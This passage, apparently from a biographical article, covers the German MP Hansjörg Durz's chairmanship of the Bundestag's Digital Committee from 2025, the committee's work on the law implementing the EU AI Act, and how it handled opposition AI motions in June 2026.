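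Limiting the duties in this way would help small developers, but the size of a company is only a rough guide to the risk of its model. Parsa Marvi (SPD) pointed to disinformation, discrimination and the leaking of sensitive personal data as dangers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP) accused the CDU/CSU of missing this technology altogether, saying the AI strategies it had helped shape in government did not even mention generative AI.

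The Bundestag's account does not name Durz among the speakers. The paper and the motion were positions of the whole CDU/CSU group, so they should not count as his personal statements.

### The chapter with Jan-Hendrik Kuntze

That year, Durz and Jan-Hendrik Kuntze, who worked in his parliamentary office, wrote about AI in chapter 14 of *Künstliche Intelligenz und menschliche Gesellschaft*, an open-access book from the academic publisher De Gruyter. László Kovács of the Augsburg University of Applied Sciences edited the book, and many of the other contributors also worked at the university. According to Kovács's abstract, the book is about where and why people will remain irreplaceable if AI surpasses human intelligence.

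The book's *Autorenverzeichnis* (2023), its list of contributors, places only Durz and Kuntze in a political office. The others worked at universities, research institutes or, in one case, a museum. The list identifies Durz by his parliamentary posts, but he and Kuntze signed the chapter, which makes it a more direct source for his thinking on AI than the Enquete report or the CDU/CSU group's papers.

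## Chair of the Digital Committee since 2025

The CDU/CSU group returned to government in May 2025, again in coalition with the SPD. The new government created Germany's first federal ministry devoted to digital policy, the Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, under Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive. The Bundestag widened the Digital Committee's remit to match.

The committee first met on 22 May 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025), and Durz has chaired it since. The CDU/CSU group, which had the right to fill the post, nominated him. He was still signing the committee's papers as chair in July 2026.

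### Seats and remit

The CDU/CSU has ten of the committee's 30 seats, including Durz's own. The AfD has seven, the SPD six, the Greens four and the Left three. The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD therefore has 16 votes against the opposition's 14. If Durz alone sided with the opposition, the vote would be 15 to 15, and a tie defeats a proposal under Bundestag rules. Even then, the coalition would lose only the committee's recommendation, because the full Bundestag makes the final decision.

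The committee deals with AI and other digital policy, putting public services online, cutting red tape and writing laws that achieve their purpose. Several ministries share these subjects, so ministers other than Wildberger also visit. The labour minister, Bärbel Bas, came in March 2026 and the research minister, Dorothee Bär, in April. The Bundestag's agenda for 8 July, *31. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), opens with a public discussion with Thorsten Frei, the head of the Chancellery.

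State modernisation often involves small practical problems, such as the PIN for the online function of German identity cards. The committee questioned the digital ministry about this PIN on 25 February 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2026). About a quarter of Germans use the online function, and many others probably do not know their PIN. The state used to reset PINs free of charge by letter, but stopped in 2024 to save money. A plan to charge €13.33 then failed in the Bundesrat. The problem had become urgent because the ministry wants to launch a digital wallet for identity documents on 2 January 2027, and people need the PIN to set it up.

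In January the committee took up a report by the Federal Court of Audit on open data, government data that anyone may use. Jan Fasswald, who led the audit, told members that the government did not really know how much progress it had made. It was tracking 68 measures but had no good way to tell whether they were having any effect.

### Who speaks for the CDU/CSU

Durz chairs the committee, but the CDU/CSU group's main voice on digital policy is Ralph Brinkhaus, a former chair of the group who now leads its working group on digital affairs and state modernisation. Brinkhaus spoke first for the CDU/CSU when Wildberger came to the committee in January 2026. Franziska Hoppermann, who spoke in the second round, also sits on the budget committee and was one of the rapporteurs for its report on the AI bill, the Bundestag's *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (2026).

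Ronja Kemmer ranks above all three of them as deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group, a post she has held since April 2025 (Kemmer, 2026, *Lebenslauf Ronja Kemmer*). She is responsible for research, technology and space as well as digital affairs and state modernisation, so she has to coordinate the work of more than one committee. She is only a substitute member of the Digital Committee. However, she has led the group's work on AI for longer than Durz has. She was the group's coordinator in the AI Enquete Commission, where he was an ordinary member, and then in the Digital Committee from December 2021 to February 2025.

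At the same January meeting, Durz presided while Hoppermann spoke for the CDU/CSU group. She complained that some members were using the public session to produce video clips, and asked for a return to reasonable parliamentary behaviour. Durz did not comment on the complaint, and called the next speaker when the group's time was up.

### How Durz runs meetings

Committees normally meet in private, so the published transcripts cover only the public parts of their meetings. In these, Durz opens the session, reminds visitors that they may not record it, and welcomes the guests. After an opening statement, he calls the groups in order of size, starting with the CDU/CSU. Each group has a fixed amount of time for questions and answers. When a CDU/CSU member used up much of a five-minute slot on a question about open data, Durz told Fasswald to answer within the same five minutes.

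Durz chaired the committee's discussion of an upcoming European summit on digital sovereignty on 12 November 2025 but asked no questions of his own, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025). Digital sovereignty means being able to run important digital services without depending on foreign suppliers, in practice mostly American ones. Thomas Jarzombek, the ministry's junior minister, said the state spends a nine-figure sum on Microsoft licences every year. Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens asked whether the government would try to stop the federal states from spending money from a special fund on such licences. Jarzombek replied that this was up to the states.

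Durz also asked no questions during the discussion with Wildberger in January, although it touched on his own party. Johannes Schätzl (SPD) criticised an agreement between Microsoft and Bavaria, where the CSU leads the government, and Wildberger defended it as a way of bundling existing contracts.

The same meeting shows the limits of this restrained style. Sonja Lemke of the Left said that the federal administration had carried out no risk assessment for a third of its AI applications and had put at least ten in too low a risk category under the AI Act. She asked whether the government would check them again. Wildberger replied that models were tested before they came onto the market and that he favoured European ones, which did not answer her question. Lemke had time left to press him but moved on to energy use. Durz did not press Wildberger for an answer either, which a German committee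 chair is not expected to do on a member's behalf.

Lenhard also asked Wildberger about people using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and children. Wildberger called this a huge problem but had no solution yet.

Durz's remarks in these discussions were mainly procedural or polite. He told members that the livestream had not worked at the start, thanked Wildberger for the past year's cooperation and said that everyone was looking forward to the summit. He did not set out a position on AI, digital sovereignty or state modernisation. In January 2021, by contrast, he spoke for his group on competition law and announced the birth of a "social digital market economy".

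### The German law implementing the AI Act

The committee's most important AI bill so far designated the authorities that enforce the AI Act in Germany. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to choose its own authorities. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for doing so, partly because the previous coalition had collapsed in November 2024. The government's bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, is dated 9 March 2026.

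The bill gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. As the market surveillance authority, the agency would check AI systems already on the market or in use. If it suspected a violation, it could demand documents and order the company to fix the problem. If the company failed to do so, the agency could have the system withdrawn. It could also impose fines, which under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices.

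Some other regulators would remain responsible for their existing fields. The financial regulator BaFin, for example, would supervise certain AI systems used by banks. The Federal Network Agency would also take complaints, advise companies and run a regulatory sandbox. Durz's project group in the AI Enquete Commission had recommended such sandboxes in 2019.

AI in policing, migration and the courts was more controversial. The AI Act requires member states to have data protection authorities or an equally independent body supervise these uses. Germany's data protection authorities wanted this role, but the government proposed an independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency. This would keep more of the expertise in one place, but it made the chamber's independence a central question.

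The Bundestag held its first reading on 20 March, and the committee's expert hearing followed only three days later. Preparations had started earlier. The committee paper with Bitkom's statement, Pawelczyk (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, is dated 18 March. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) contains ten witnesses:

| Proposed by | Witnesses |
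|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Patrick Glauner, professor of AI in Deggendorf; Robert Kilian, German AI Association; Marvin Pawelczyk, Bitkom |
| SPD | Miika Blinn, Federation of German Consumer Organisations; Lajla Fetic, appliedAI Institute for Europe |
| Greens | Jonas Botta, German Research Institute for Public Administration |
| Left | Pia Sombetzki, AlgorithmWatch |
| The whole committee | Klaus Müller, Federal Network Agency; Claudia Plattner, Federal Office for Information Security; Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Federal Commissioner for Data Protection |

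The groups chose witnesses who reflected their priorities. Two of the CDU/CSU's three represented business associations, while the SPD invited a consumer advocate and the Left invited an organisation that investigates harm from automated decisions. The whole committee invited three witnesses, all heads of authorities with a direct interest in the bill. Müller's agency stood to gain new powers, and Specht-Riemenschneider's was an obvious alternative for the most sensitive of those powers.

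The committee completed its work on 10 June with the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The coalition had proposed changes to the bill shortly beforehand. The Greens complained that these changes took too little account of the experts' advice. They considered the supervisory structure too weak, with too few resources, unclear responsibilities and no truly independent oversight. They also wanted a compulsory public register of the AI systems that authorities use, so that people could see where and why the state uses AI.

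The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, along with a resolution, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July and appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July. Its core is a new act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI, abbreviated in German as KI-MIG.

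The Greens also criticised the government for taking until March 2026 to present the bill. The delay mattered less for high-risk AI because an EU amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. The amendment took effect on 27 July, the day before the German law appeared. But the Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, had applied since February 2025, and Germany went well over a year without a law that settled who should enforce them.

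### The AI motions of June 2026

On the day it finished work on the bill, the committee also advised the Bundestag to reject two opposition motions on AI. The Greens had written one of them in October 2025, before the government presented its bill. They wanted to give the Federal Network Agency enough staff and money and to rule out AI systems that identify people in public places by their faces or other biometric features, whether live or from recordings. They also asked for a review of the rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because of the risks to consumers, data protection and IT security.

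The Left's motion of March 2026 focused on the harm AI can do to society through discrimination, job losses, surveillance at work and electricity use. The party wanted the government to oppose any loosening of the AI Act at EU level, including the amendment that later postponed the high-risk duties.

| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (21/2349) | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | Left |
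| Left (21/4758) | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | none |

According to the Bundestag's report on the Greens' motion, the Left abstained because it considered the motion superfluous after the Greens had put their main demands into a newer draft resolution. All six advising committees voted on the motion on the same day, with the same result.

The majority said little about the substance of the motions. The CDU/CSU rejected both on the grounds that it was grateful to the government for its work on the EU amendment. This responded to the Left, which opposed the amendment, but did not address the Greens' concerns about staffing or facial recognition. The SPD argued that the government's bill already met the main aims of both motions and that developments in the EU had overtaken them. The AfD accused the Greens of using their motion to create more advisory boards for civil society groups.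 According to the Bundestag's report on the Left's motion, the AfD rejected it as a brake on competition and innovation.

The Left considered it highly problematic for officials to use AI in discretionary decisions if nobody can trace how the system reaches its results. The AI Enquete Commission, which included Durz, had taken a very similar position in 2020, calling such systems unsuitable for these decisions. The committee voted on the Left's motion as a whole, and the CDU/CSU had plenty of other reasons to reject it, so the vote does not show that the group had changed its mind.

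In its own motion, the AfD called for a "national" push to bring Germany to the top in digital technology. The Bundestag scheduled a debate on the motion for 12 June, according to *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (Hausding, 2026).

### What a chair's signature means

Durz signed both recommendations to reject the motions, but his signature only confirms what the committee decided and does not show his own opinion. As chair, he would also have had to sign a recommendation to adopt the Greens' motion if the committee had backed it.

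Five rapporteurs, one from each group, signed the reports below Durz. Lenhard, named first on the Greens' motion, and Lemke, named first on the Left's, each signed a report recommending the rejection of a motion they had written. The rapporteur for the CDU/CSU was Marvin Schulz, not Durz.

The reports record votes by group rather than by person. Durz very probably voted with the CDU/CSU, but this is an inference from party discipline. His signature on an agenda is even weaker evidence of his position. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for a June meeting has his name at the end and includes a Greens motion for a tax on large digital companies, but this does not show that he supports the tax.

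### Abgeordnetenwatch

The committee papers reveal little about Durz's own views, so questions from voters could be a useful alternative. On the German website Abgeordnetenwatch, anyone can put a public question to a member of parliament. The site also publishes how members voted, and in 2017 Durz complained about how it presented his votes.

According to the site, Durz had answered 4% of 27 questions as of July 2026, which works out at one answer. This figure does not show how he treats letters and emails. Some members refuse on principle to answer questions on the site and ask voters to write to them directly.

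Norbert B. asked one of the unanswered questions, *Was wollen Sie mithilfe von "Agentic AI" an Regierung und Verwaltung verändern?*, after referring Durz to a paper on AI agents in government. According to the paper's summary, governments were already slow to adopt new technology and would fall further behind as companies began to use AI agents. Norbert B. asked what Durz thought of the paper and what he was doing to make the German administration more digital. Durz had not replied by 22 July 2026.

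The committee had meanwhile taken up the subject itself. Its agenda for 22 April, *25. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), includes a government report on the use of AI agents in the federal administration. Unlike the July discussion with Frei, this item is not marked as public, so Norbert B. probably could not have watched it.
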